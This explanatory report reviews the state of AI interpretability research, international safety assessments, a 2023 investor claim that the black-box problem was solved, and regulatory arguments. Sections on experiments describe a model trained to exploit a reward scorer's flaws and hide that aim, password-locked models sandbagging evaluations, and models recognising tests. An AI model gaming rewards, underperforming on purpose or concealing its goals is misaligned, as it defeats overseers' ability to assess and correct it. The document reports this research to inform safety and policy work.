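Singapore's government has organised two conferences to agree on priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the first, in April 2025. Their report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), combined the *International AI Safety Report* with research agendas from bodies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, NIST and the UK institute. Participants then commented on several drafts. This method is better for finding out what researchers want to work on than whether a technique works, because organisations seldom play down their own research in the agendas they publish.

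The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), reports that some developers have begun to use mechanistic interpretability to monitor models while they run and, alongside other evaluations, to check whether a model behaves as intended. But it says it is "unclear if and how much unique, practical value" the techniques offer. It states that the main goal of safety-focused interpretability research should be to find out whether new techniques have practical advantages over existing ones.

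The interim report had raised nearly the same doubt two years earlier, when it found that the tools did not consistently beat simpler techniques. The 2026 report went further by also comparing new techniques with simple methods that use a model's internals, so a complicated tool could fail the test even if looking inside the model was worthwhile.

The Singapore summary for policymakers covers the most urgent research in seven areas. Under loss of control, it lists tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to keep a model's written reasoning honest and readable. Mechanistic interpretability is not on that list.

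### The UN panel's preliminary report

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. *AI explained*, from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for western Europe, describes the panel's role as scientific, not regulatory. The panel published its first findings in July 2026 in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026). The findings represent a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

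The panel wrote that interpretability methods were becoming more important in the search for hidden dangerous behaviour. One of its two examples was having a model write out its reasoning before it answers, which is a loose use of the word "interpretability". The panel accepted that this reasoning has to be faithful, but it was often unfaithful in Arcuschin and colleagues' loan experiment.

The other example was a classifier that researchers train on a model's internal numbers to detect, for instance, whether the model is being honest. The panel pointed out that outside evaluators can use such a classifier on a company's private model only if the company gives them deeper access than they usually have.

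The panel gave no success rate for either example. In a separate list of possible future developments, it placed "mature interpretability tools" in the medium term, after early AI agents and before self-improving ones. It gave no year for "medium term", but the placement implies that the tools were not mature in 2026.

The General Assembly also restricted the panel to non-military uses of AI, so the panel cannot assess the Action Plan's premise that poor understanding of models limits their use in defence.

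| Assessment | Contributors | Judgement on interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 75 experts | "Severely limited"; not consistently better than simpler techniques |
| First full edition, January 2025 | 96 experts | "Severely limited", with some progress |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | More than 100 experts | Outputs cannot yet be reliably explained |
| Second Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | More than 100 contributors from 13 countries | In use at some developers; practical advantage unclear |
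| UN panel, July 2026 | 40 members | Growing in importance; mature tools still to come |

### How independent the assessments are

The agreement in the table is weaker evidence because many of the same people worked on the assessments. Bengio chaired both editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, sat on the steering committee in Singapore and co-chairs the UN panel. Stephen Casper, who has long studied the weaknesses of interpretability tools, was in the writing group for the interim report and the 2026 edition, and was a lead writer of the second Singapore Consensus. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir belong to the UN panel and advised on the 2026 edition.

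The documents also depend on one another. The Singapore document builds on the *International AI Safety Report*, and the UN panel repeatedly cites the report's 2026 edition. Together they are therefore much weaker evidence than five independent reviews of the research would be.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) made a related complaint in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* a week after the report came out, arguing that the panel's value comes from its independence and that it had not shown how it secures this. They criticized the panel's procedures, not its findings on interpretability. Those findings are cautious, and the panel's members from AI companies would have had more reason to exaggerate the research's progress than to understate it.

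### What the experiments show

Primary research from 2025 and 2026 largely supports the panels. It also shows more precisely what "partial understanding" amounts to.

#### Tracing a model's steps

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published attempts to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, reached its answers. They trained a substitute for parts of the network. The substitute is made of features that people can label more easily than neurons. For a given prompt, they then mapped which features influenced which others.

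In one prompt, the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. On the map, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which led to the answer, Austin. To check this in the real model, they replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered Sacramento. This is stronger evidence than a plausible label, because they predicted the effect of a change inside the model and then observed it.

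Anthropic's 2025 paper "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Even then, the method captured only part of the model's computation, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. Analysing how a model assesses a loan application or carries out a long task as an agent would be far harder.

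#### Finding a hidden aim

Samuel Marks and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could discover a model's aim. They trained the model to get high scores from an automated scoring system, including by exploiting the system's flaws. For example, the model had learned from invented documents that the system gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. It had also learned not to reveal its aim.

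Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that could examine its weights and training data found its hidden aim, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. But the successful teams combined sparse autoencoders, an interpretability method, with ordinary questioning and searches of the training data, so their success can't be attributed to interpretability alone. Few outside auditors would get access to a company's training data.

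*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in January 2026, reports a similar test of the company's own pre-release checks. The title's claim covers only overt sabotage, which is an important limit because a model that conceals its sabotage would be harder to catch.

#### Detecting deliberate underperformance

The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging exercise, mentioned earlier, was a harder test because one team was trying to outwit the other. A "red team" trained five models. Some did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and others were decoys. The red team also gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to distract the investigators. A "blue team" then tried ten detection methods, with what the institute calls "mixed success".

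Methods that used only the models' outputs failed when a sandbagging model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that used the models' internals did better, but not reliably. Training the models briefly on the task worked best, and a single correct example was enough to bring out the sandbagging models' full ability. But the training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a rise in the score did not prove that a model had been holding back.

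This result is consistent with the doubts in the Singapore paper. Someone who wants to know how capable a model is may learn more from training it a little further than from analysing its internals, and does not need to know why it did badly at first.

The AI Security Institute's wider published work contains little about model internals. Its first public overview of frontier models drew on two years of tests in areas such as cyber security, biology and autonomous behaviour, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). In May 2026 the institute published a further report on how people oversee AI systems and how that oversight could get worse as the systems improve.

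#### Classifiers for honesty and misuse

The UN panel cites a 2023 study for its honesty classifier. In that study, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on the internal numbers of small, openly available models as they processed true and false statements. It correctly labelled 71 to 83 per cent of new statements, depending on the model, where guessing would get about half right. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tried the method again later that year and found that it failed after simple changes to the statements, such as adding "not". A classifier like this detects something related to truth in familiar sentences, which is much less than is needed to answer the panel's example question, "Is this model being honest?"

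Classifiers have been more successful at a narrower job. The Singapore writers' example of monitoring models at runtime is a 2026 paper by János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who built classifiers that read Gemini's internal numbers to catch people trying to misuse it. Their test case was cyberattacks. Earlier versions had struggled when prompts went from short to long, so the team redesigned them to cope. Google put classifiers of this kind into use. They need little extra computation because the model has already produced the numbers, but they detect a type of request and do not explain how the model responds to it.

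### What the laboratories say about their progress

Interpretability researchers at the leading companies disagree about how much to expect from the field. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) wrote that his team at Google DeepMind had given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now chooses problems connected to a specific safety goal and measures its success using today's models.

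One of Nanda's reasons came from work at Anthropic, a rival. Its researchers wanted to know how a version of Claude Sonnet would behave if it did not treat the situation as a possible test. They used steering, which changes a model's internal numbers, as Tripathy and Buckmann did in their mortgage study. According to Nanda, this simple method was more effective than complex ones. That supports the practical use of model internals but weakens the case for the more ambitious tools, which had taken up much of the field's effort.

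Anthropic is more optimistic. Its research page describes techniques for understanding a model's inner workings "in plain language", which make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning. One of them, the natural language autoencoder, trains Claude to translate its internal numbers into readable text. Another study found what the company calls a mental workspace, which holds thoughts that do not appear in the model's output.

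A translation of this kind raises the old problem of having no known correct answer to check it against. An autoencoder compresses something and then rebuilds it, and engineers normally judge it by how closely the rebuilt version matches the original. A good match would show that the text had preserved the information, but it would not prove that a person reading the text had understood it correctly. Anthropic also sells the models it studies, so its summary is better evidence of what its researchers have built than of how reliable the method is.

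The most recent independent overview is closer to Nanda's view. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues, with Bengio among their senior advisers, examined whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They see practical uses for the research in editing, steering and monitoring models, and they argue that ordinary safety training and testing are not robust against a deceptive model. But they find it "not clear if the current mechanistic approaches are suitable and sufficient" for the failures that other methods handle badly.

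They also list faults in sparse autoencoders. Some features never activate, others duplicate one another, and retraining from a different random starting point can produce different features. If two runs on the same model find different concepts, an auditor cannot treat either list as complete. Barez and colleagues say that one risk of using this research for safety is false confidence based on a partial or mistaken understanding.

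### Whether governments acted on the assessments

Ministers have often praised these reports. In a joint foreword to the 2025 edition, the British and French ministers responsible for AI called it a "landmark report", and Britain's AI minister described the 2026 edition as "an essential tool for policymakers and world leaders". Such praise shows that a government values an assessment in general, but a finding counts as a reason for a decision only if officials cite it when explaining why they chose a particular measure.

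In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators cite the recommendations of an expert working group that Governor Newsom had convened. Those recommendations concerned transparency and incident reporting, as do the law's main duties.

The stated reasons for the decisions on interpretability described earlier do not include these assessments. The Action Plan's paragraph on interpretability cites no sources, and DARPA refers to the Action Plan. When Britain launched the Alignment Project, the government talked about trust, and the institute talked about loss of control.

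If an official assessment influenced policy without anyone recording it, this most likely happened in Britain. The institute that provided staff for the *International AI Safety Report* made interpretability a priority of its Alignment Project fund six months after the report's January 2025 edition. Its officials must have known the report's finding that current methods were severely limited, but they also employed interpretability researchers and could have reached that conclusion without the report. The institute published its sandbagging results more than four months after the fund launched, so those results cannot have prompted it.

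In November 2026, Prime Minister Burnham cited the institute's letter as a reason for a proposed agreement on controlling AI. This is a clearer case of a politician explicitly using a scientific judgement as a reason, though not for a rule or for funding.

Most of the assessments were not written to recommend decisions. The *International AI Safety Report* avoids policy recommendations, and the UN panel aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Only the Singapore document is openly intended to inform research funding. The United States, which has the most specific government programme on interpretability, has also become less involved. A US Commerce Department official sat on the advisory panel for the interim report, but the country is not among those listed as nominating members for the 2026 edition.

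## Statements to governments that the black-box problem was solved

Six months before the first of those assessments came out, the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told President Biden that recent advances had resolved the black-box problem. It made the same claim to the British Parliament and to a US Senate forum, as part of its case for light regulation of open-source AI. The claim was false, and two of its signatories later admitted this. No government is known to have acted on the claim.

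### Three documents, one claim

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, according to NTIA, a Commerce Department agency. Andreessen Horowitz objected to the order in a letter a few days later, too late to affect its text. In *Open Source AI*, a blog post dated 3 November, McNamara (2023) said he was among the signatories and criticised the order's "broad definitions".

The firm wrote that advocates of safety guidelines often bring up the "black box" nature of AI models, but that recent advances had "resolved this issue". It did not say which advances. According to If Anyone Builds It, the signatories included Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. The Press Herald also names the heads of the AI startups Replit and Mistral and of the e-commerce company Shopify. LeCun's signature probably gave the claim the most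 credibility, because a politician could reasonably assume that a famous neural network researcher had checked it.

The firm also sent the claim to a House of Lords committee that was studying large language models. Parliament published the submission as written evidence 127070, and the committee cites it as LLM0114. Its exact date is uncertain. techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released* says the call for evidence ran from July to September 2023, but If Anyone Builds It places the submission after the letter to Biden. LLM0114 is among the highest reference numbers in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), which is consistent with a late submission.

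Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, repeated the claim to the Senate in December 2023, in slightly different words but with the same meaning (Casado, 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*). His statement was for one of a series of forums on AI that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, was hosting with three other senators. The forums were discussions, not committee hearings, so participants did not give formal testimony. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had already spoken at a forum on innovation (Office of Senator Chuck Schumer, *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*).

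| Document | Date | What recent advances had supposedly done |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to President Biden | By 3 November 2023 | "resolved this issue" |
| Casado's statement to the Senate forum | 6 December 2023 | "solved this problem" |
| Evidence to the House of Lords | Probably after the letter, and before the committee sent its report to print on 29 January 2024 | "resolved this issue" |

The three statements were not separate judgements about the science. Parts of Andreessen Horowitz's *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* match Casado's statement almost word for word. Casado wrote about America's place as a "technological beacon", and the British version refers to the UK's instead. But it still tells the Lords that "America's AI leadership is crucial". The firm evidently wrote the material for an American audience and then reused it.

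### Why the firm needed the claim

Casado made the claim while arguing against a ban on open-source AI, which in this debate mostly means models whose weights anyone can download. He started from ordinary software, where thousands of people can read published code, find the flaws and get them fixed, while flaws in secret code may stay hidden for a long time. He concluded that this scrutiny makes open software safe and "overbearing regulations unnecessary".

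This reasoning is hard to apply to neural networks, because nobody can find a flaw by reading a model's published weights. The comparison with software works only if people can tell what the weights do, which is probably why the firm brought up the black-box problem.

John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, told the Lords committee that the civil aviation industry designs software so that engineers can find faults quickly, and that this kind of analysis was not yet possible for large language models. As an example, the committee noted in a footnote that when a computer failure disrupted British air traffic control in 2014, engineers found the bug within 45 minutes.

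The firm's claim seems to be about opacity rather than secrecy. The firm described the problem as one of models whose logic "is not transparent", and it credited technical advances, not publication, with solving it. Reading the claim as being about secrecy would be more charitable, because publishing a model's weights does end secrecy.

The firm could have used the black-box problem honestly to support open models. Researchers need a network's weights to study its internals, so the less people understand these models, the stronger the case for letting more people examine them. Casado came close to this argument later in the same statement, when he wrote that academics mostly cannot afford to build large models and could not contribute to the field without open ones.

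Even a real solution to the black-box problem would not have addressed the main worry about open models, which was misuse. NTIA warned that malicious actors could adapt them to cause harm. Google DeepMind told the Lords that once a model is openly available, people can get around its safeguards and nobody can reverse the spread of its capabilities. A better understanding of the model would help someone who downloads it to write malware.

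The firm also had a financial interest in the outcome. *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), a later Andreessen Horowitz submission to the US government, describes the firm as a leading investor in open-source AI developers. Several signatories had a similar interest, since Meta and Mistral both release open models. This doesn't make the firm's other arguments wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence for a technical claim that removed an objection to its investments. Casado cited no research for the claim, although he opened his statement by asking for "factual, data-driven analysis" of AI.

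### Replies and admissions

Interpretability researchers rejected the claim. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". *If Anyone Builds It* quotes his reply, along with Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, who said in 2024 that it is accurate to say "we don't understand how neural networks work".

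Nanda and Gao work for companies that sell closed models, so they may have had a reason to contradict an investor in open ones. But they would also have gained from saying that their own field had succeeded. Their view also agrees with the international assessment of May 2024.

By June 2024, Casado had acknowledged, when pressed, that the statement was not true, and Carmack had called it "clearly incorrect". Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and didn't care much about the issue. His explanation suggests that the list of signatories is poor evidence of what experts believed about interpretability in 2023. People may have signed because they agreed with the letter about open-source AI, and paid little attention to one sentence on another subject.

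The official record still seems uncorrected. *If Anyone Builds It* says its writers know of no attempt by the firm or any signatory to tell either government that the claim was wrong. As campaigners, they would not necessarily have heard about a private letter. But the copy of Casado's statement on Schumer's Senate website has no correction attached, and the Lords committee published its correspondence with ministers and regulators during the inquiry, so it had an obvious place to publish a correction if the firm had sent one.

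An uncorrected claim can still do some harm. A researcher or official who finds the evidence on Parliament's website years later will see a confident statement from a well-known technology investment firm, but no sign that one of its partners has withdrawn it.

### Whether the claim had any effect

#### The House of Lords

The Lords report is the best test, because the committee had the firm's evidence and wrote about the same question. Its members took evidence from 41 expert witnesses and went through more than 900 pages of written submissions before they published their conclusions on 2 February 2024. They described language models as black boxes in at least four places:

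- In explaining how the models work, they wrote that it is not always possible to trace how a model gets from a particular input to a particular output, though researchers were trying to improve this.
- They listed the difficulty of interpreting "black-box processes" among the reasons for doubt about how soon organisations should use the models in high-stakes work.
- They warned that if a model built into the water or power supply suddenly failed, the fault could be extremely hard to fix because of the model's black-box nature.
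- They wrote that black-box decision-making makes it particularly hard to ensure that language models are explainable and accountable.

For the first statement, the committee relied on Sense about Science, a charity that promotes the use of evidence. Its sources for the second included Google and Microsoft, two of the companies that would presumably have had to solve the black-box problem. It did not cite Andreessen Horowitz for either statement.

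The members cited the firm's submission in at least nine footnotes on subjects other than black boxes, including market competition, the cost of computing for universities and the risk that large companies would shape regulation to suit themselves. They also quoted its warning against a "government-protected cartel" of large AI businesses. They seem to have used the parts they found helpful and left out the claim about black boxes, without saying publicly that it was wrong.

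The committee's position on open models was fairly close to the firm's. It concluded that banning them would be disproportionate and that regulation should not stifle low-risk ones. It also thought fears of human extinction were exaggerated. The firm may not have persuaded the committee, since other witnesses made similar arguments. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, for example, asked the government to make open innovation an explicit aim. The members favoured open models even though they believed that nobody fully understood them. They also asked the AI Safety Institute to review how far it is safe to publish the code, weights and training data of some types of model.

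The committee's belief that the problem was unsolved affected one of its conclusions. Its members thought a language model commissioned for the British government could be very valuable, but only if developers could resolve problems of reliability, ethics, security and interpretability. If they had accepted the firm's claim, they would not have needed the condition about interpretability.

#### The White House and the Senate

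In Washington, the claim could still have influenced how officials carried out the executive order. Biden had told the Commerce Department to consult experts and recommend by July 2024 how to manage the benefits and risks of open models, which he had not banned. The department's report came out on 30 July and, according to Fortune (2024), concluded that there was no need "right now" to restrict companies from making key components of powerful AI systems widely available.

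This was the outcome the firm wanted, but there is no evidence that the black-box claim contributed to it. Officials could decide against restrictions for the time being because they had too little evidence of danger, whether or not they thought anyone understood the models. The firm also made arguments that did not depend on interpretability. Casado told the press that requiring companies to report to the government would make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, told Axios (2024) in Washington that winter that parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture".

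The senators had already heard the opposite claim when Casado wrote to them. WRAL TechWire (2023) reported on 1 December that Mike Capps, another participant in the forums, regarded generative AI as essentially a black box for its users, because it cannot explain how it reached an answer or which data it used. Capps also had a commercial interest, since his company, Howso, makes a different kind of AI that can point to the stored examples behind each answer. Investors in generative AI and a competitor had thus given the same senators contradictory accounts of the science that suited their own interests. The bills on interpretability that members of Congress introduced in 2025 and 2026 are based on the premise that Capps was right about the problem.

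### Whether AI laboratories encouraged the misconception

Some researchers thought their own field was partly to blame. In May 2024 Anthropic published the study in which its researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Stephen Casper, who helped write the scientific assessments, criticised how the company presented this kind of work. He argued that when people in government believe interpretability is solved, or certain to be solved, researchers have to ask where that belief came from. He expected that claims such as Anthropic's, that sparse autoencoders find interpretable features in large models, had contributed to it.

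Others replied that this was unfair to Anthropic. Its researchers had written in the paper that they could not be sure their method was capturing what they cared about. Chris Olah, who helped lead the work, had told a reporter that many other challenges lay ahead. Casper agreed that the team had been good about noting the remaining work, but he still thought the headline claims contributed to the misconception.

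Olah told the reporter that challenges remained, but that the one that had seemed scariest "no longer seems like a roadblock". A specialist would understand that there was still a lot of work to do, but someone who wanted to dismiss the black-box problem could quote only the second half of the remark.

One participant in the discussion suggested that researchers should write defensively, so that lobbyists cannot easily misuse their sentences, but admitted that this would be a nuisance and might not be worth the effort. It might not have helped in this case, because the firm quoted no research and referred only vaguely to "recent advancements".

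The May 2024 study is also unlikely to be the source of the claim, because it came out about six months after the firm's letter. A more likely source is an Anthropic paper from October 2023, published a few weeks before the letter, which described using a sparse autoencoder to find interpretable features in a language model with only one layer. Commercial models have dozens of layers. Enthusiastic accounts of the paper may have reached the firm, but a careful reader would not have concluded from it that researchers could explain the models companies were selling.

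Another critic of Casper's argument said that nobody had misled the firm and that it was lying to governments. The firm was lying only if it knew in 2023 that the claim was false, and Casado's later admission does not establish that it did. Carelessness fits the evidence at least as well, since Carmack signed without proofreading and somebody sent the Lords a passage about American leadership. Casper's concern is reasonable as a warning about future publicity, but it explains little about what the firm wrote in 2023.

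### Open models without the claim

It is not established whether anyone has told legislators since 2023 that the black-box problem is solved. A witness who said so now would contradict the heads of the leading laboratories. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 how poorly people understand current models, as did Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in 2025.

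Andreessen Horowitz still campaigns for open models. In July 2026 it joined Hugging Face, IBM and other companies in signing NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which argued that open-weight AI could strengthen competition, extend American technological leadership and reduce risk. The first two arguments do not depend on anyone being able to explain a model's outputs.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration supported open models while taking the view that the black-box problem was still unsolved.

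## Interpretability in arguments for and against regulation

Andreessen Horowitz's claim that the black-box problem was solved was unusual. Most people who bring interpretability into debates on regulation agree that nobody can reliably explain what frontier models do. Five arguments start from this premise but reach different conclusions about what governments should do, because each adds a different assumption.

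| What governments should do | Proponents | What the argument assumes besides poor understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict development | Stuart Russell; Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Powerful systems that nobody understands are too dangerous |
| Fund research before regulating | The White House, in effect, in 2025 | Rules written now would be bad ones, and there is time to wait |
| Avoid duties to explain or guarantee behaviour | Dean Ball; Andreessen Horowitz | Nobody can meet such duties, and the technology is worth having anyway |
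| Keep rules light and restrict chip exports | Dario Amodei in 2025 | Interpretability will mature if researchers get a little more time |
| Require tests | Alex London; Amodei in 2023 | Tests can show that a system is safe enough |

### Restricting development

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the first argument to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). He said that for most of AI's history researchers had understood the systems they built, but that the "internal principles of operation" of large language models were a mystery. He said developers did not know what goals the models had picked up by imitating people. He thought safe AI needed "analytic predictability", as an aircraft's autopilot does.

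Russell had signed an open letter that spring calling for a six-month pause, but he did not ask the senators for one, and the chair, Richard Blumenthal, said he didn't think a pause would happen. Russell proposed that regulators take a system off the market if it broke certain rules, such as by defaming a real person or helping terrorists build a biological weapon. The developer could sell the system again only after demonstrating that it would never repeat the fault. A company that couldn't do this might go out of business, so it would have a strong reason to understand its system, or to redesign the system until the company did understand it. Russell expected developers to say that such a demonstration was too hard, and told the senators that the difficulty was no excuse.

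He used nuclear power as an example. By his account, regulators first required reactor designers to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and later tightened this to once in ten million years. With 400 reactors running, the first standard would allow an accident about every 25 years and the second about every 25,000. Engineers can make such a claim only because they understand the materials and the design, since nobody can run a reactor for ten million years to check.

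In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers cannot choose an AI system's goals because they grow the system rather than design it. They argue that an AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone while pursuing some other goal, and they call for an international treaty to halt work on more powerful AI.

Opacity alone doesn't make a system dangerous, which is a problem for this line of argument. A small neural network that reads handwritten postcodes is also hard to interpret, but nobody wants to ban it. The case for restriction must therefore rest on separate evidence about the capabilities and possible goals of powerful systems. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept that, but reply that engineers usually learn from accidents, whereas people who lost control of a superhuman AI would not get a second attempt. The dispute is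 then mostly about whether such systems are coming and how they would behave, and interpretability research can settle only part of it.

Better interpretability could give Russell's developers the demonstration they needed to return to the market, but for Yudkowsky, a good detector could provide a reason to stop but not to continue. He argued in a 2022 essay that finding a dangerous plan inside a model doesn't tell anyone how to remove it, and that training a model until a detector stops finding such plans may partly teach it to hide them.

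### Funding research before regulating

No witness at the 2023 hearing asked for research instead of regulation. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan came closest to this position, recommending interpretability research while telling agencies to find and remove rules that hindered AI. The argument for this position would be that officials who can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one will write bad rules.

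Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that if nobody could measure the dangers, any system of regulation would be "a rubber stamp". He asked for money for NIST and for a national computing resource for researchers, but he wanted compulsory tests at the same time. Yoshua Bengio, the third witness, also wanted both funding and regulation, asking for as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable, and for licences for developers.

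The main objection, from Russell's testimony, is that public research can't keep up. He estimated that investment in companies working towards human-level AI was about $10 billion a month, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. A thousandth of one month's investment would be $10 million, more than three times the rough estimate given earlier for a year of AI Forge's interpretability projects. Russell thought that recalls would redirect some of the private money towards understanding the systems. If he was right, a government that waits for research before regulating is delaying the largest potential source of funding for that research.

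Supporters of waiting could reply that a rule attracts research money only if companies think they can comply. Otherwise, they may spend the money on lawyers and lobbying. Companies also pay for interpretability research without being legally required to. This reply is a fair point against a badly chosen rule, but it doesn't explain why research has to come first. The Action Plan also doesn't specify how much understanding would be enough for regulation to begin.

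### Duties that nobody can meet

Ball objected to rules that expect perfect explainability partly because they could in effect require developers to build weaker models. In Hyperdimensional, he drew on Stephen Wolfram's view that machine learning finds whatever solves a problem, whether or not a person can follow it. If engineers allowed only solutions that people can understand, they would lose many of the best ones. Ball inferred that there may be a trade-off between a network's power and its interpretability. He allowed that networks might still turn out to be interpretable enough for regulators and auditors.

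Russell answers that difficulty is no excuse, and the CFPB told lenders the same in its 2022 circular. Legislators don't normally lower a safety standard because one product fails to meet it.

A duty to explain every output fully works well for lending because a bank can go back to scoring applicants with a points table. Nobody knows how to build a transparent system that can do what a chatbot does, so the same duty would ban chatbots. A legislature may want to do that, but it should make the decision openly and not leave companies to discover the ban when they try to comply.

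The argument is weaker against other duties. A company that can't explain its model can still test it, limit who uses it and pay for the damage it causes. Russell made this point to the senators about openly released models. He said that if a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer made a bomb, a warning on the packet would not free the company from liability.

### Light rules while the research catches up

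Amodei made the fourth argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He wrote that nobody could stop AI from advancing, but that people could influence the order in which things were built: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He hoped researchers would develop something like an MRI scan for AI models, which could reveal most of their faults. He thought this might take five to ten years, while extremely powerful AI could arrive by 2026 or 2027, so he argued that the research had to speed up or get more time.

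He wanted companies and universities to assign more people to interpretability. He wanted governments to require developers to disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability before releasing a model. He also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, so that democratic countries could use part of a one- or two-year lead to understand their models. He opposed a legal duty to scan models, because the methods were so undeveloped that legislators would not know what to require.

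The plan's weakness is that it doesn't oblige anyone to spend the extra time on interpretability. Export controls slow down Chinese companies, but an American company with a two-year lead over China could use that time to get ahead of its American rivals. Disclosure might reveal that a company had neglected the research, but regulators would have no power to act on that. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from the controls whether or not interpretability improved.

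Amodei replied in the essay that disclosure would let companies learn from one another and show the public which of them were behaving responsibly, so they would compete to do better. Governments could also add stricter rules once reliable methods existed. This is reasonable if the methods arrive before very powerful AI, but by his own dates they probably wouldn't.

Amodei later changed his position. In a June 2026 essay, he wrote that transparency laws, export controls and data collection on jobs "are not enough". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he also supported testing models before release. This was close to his 2023 advice to senators that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests, including third-party tests, before the public could use them.

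In 2025 he opposed compulsory scans because interpretability was immature. In 2026 he wrote that he and other safety advocates had asked for modest measures because most policymakers would not consider anything stronger, and because it was hard to design policies for effects that had not yet appeared. Both explanations can be true. But if the second is, his 2025 proposals were modest partly for political reasons, and progress or setbacks in interpretability research might not have changed them much.

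### Testing without understanding

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the fifth argument in a 2019 article on medical AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Patients could rely on these drugs because studies had shown they worked. London concluded that evidence of accuracy should count for more than an explanation when hospitals decide whether to use an AI system.

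Amodei compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes when he asked senators for compulsory tests. Medicine is the better comparison, because engineers understand aeroplanes very well. On either comparison, interpretability would be useful, but a government's ability to regulate would not depend on it.

The main difficulty is that tests give weak evidence about rare failures. If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, a regulator can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it fails less than once in a million uses, the regulator would need about three million tests without a failure. A model that failed once in a million uses would still fail about 100 times a day if it handled 100 million requests a day.

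The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. In January 2026, Iulian Serban of LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, explained to the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights why this is hard to achieve (the session's transcript is titled *Human rights and the regulation of AI*). A developer might stop a model from answering a question about building a bomb, he said, but users could then ask for a film scene in which a character builds one. If the developer blocks that too, users find another wording. He compared this to patching a leaking roof of infinite size with duct tape.

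Defenders of testing can reply that medicine regulators don't expect trials to catch everything either. Regulators collect reports of side effects after approval and withdraw drugs that turn out to be harmful. Amodei told the Senate Judiciary Committee that at least one dangerous model would probably pass the tests, and he supported a power to recall models for that reason. He compared testing AI with judging the safety of aeroplanes a few years after the invention of flight, and wanted rules that allowed new tests to be added as people learned more.

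This is a good answer for faults that people can notice and correct in time. It is much weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download because, as Amodei also pointed out, the developer can't take the model back. Models have also become better at recognising tests, so even regulators who rely on testing may need interpretability to find out whether they can trust the results.

### From a requirement to a suggestion in the Senate

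Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, made "explain" one of the four aims of his AI framework in June 2023. In his speech introducing it, he called explainability perhaps the greatest challenge in AI and said that even experts don't always know why these systems give the answers they do. He wanted to require companies to tell users, in simple terms, why a system had produced an answer and where the answer came from, without forcing the companies to reveal their algorithms. He asked companies and experts to work out how to do this. Schumer used the claim that nobody understands the models to argue for a duty to explain, the kind of duty that Ball thought no one could fully meet.

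Senators said little about interpretability at the hearing a month later. Blumenthal called black-box algorithms "a major topic of interest" and said the subcommittee would come back to them, but nobody asked about them again. His remark followed a discussion of whether social media companies should share data with researchers. Amodei had mentioned Anthropic's work on looking inside its models, which is a different kind of transparency. In September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a framework for legislation that included licences, audits, disclosure and "safety brakes" for high-risk uses. A company could meet these requirements without being able to explain its model's outputs.

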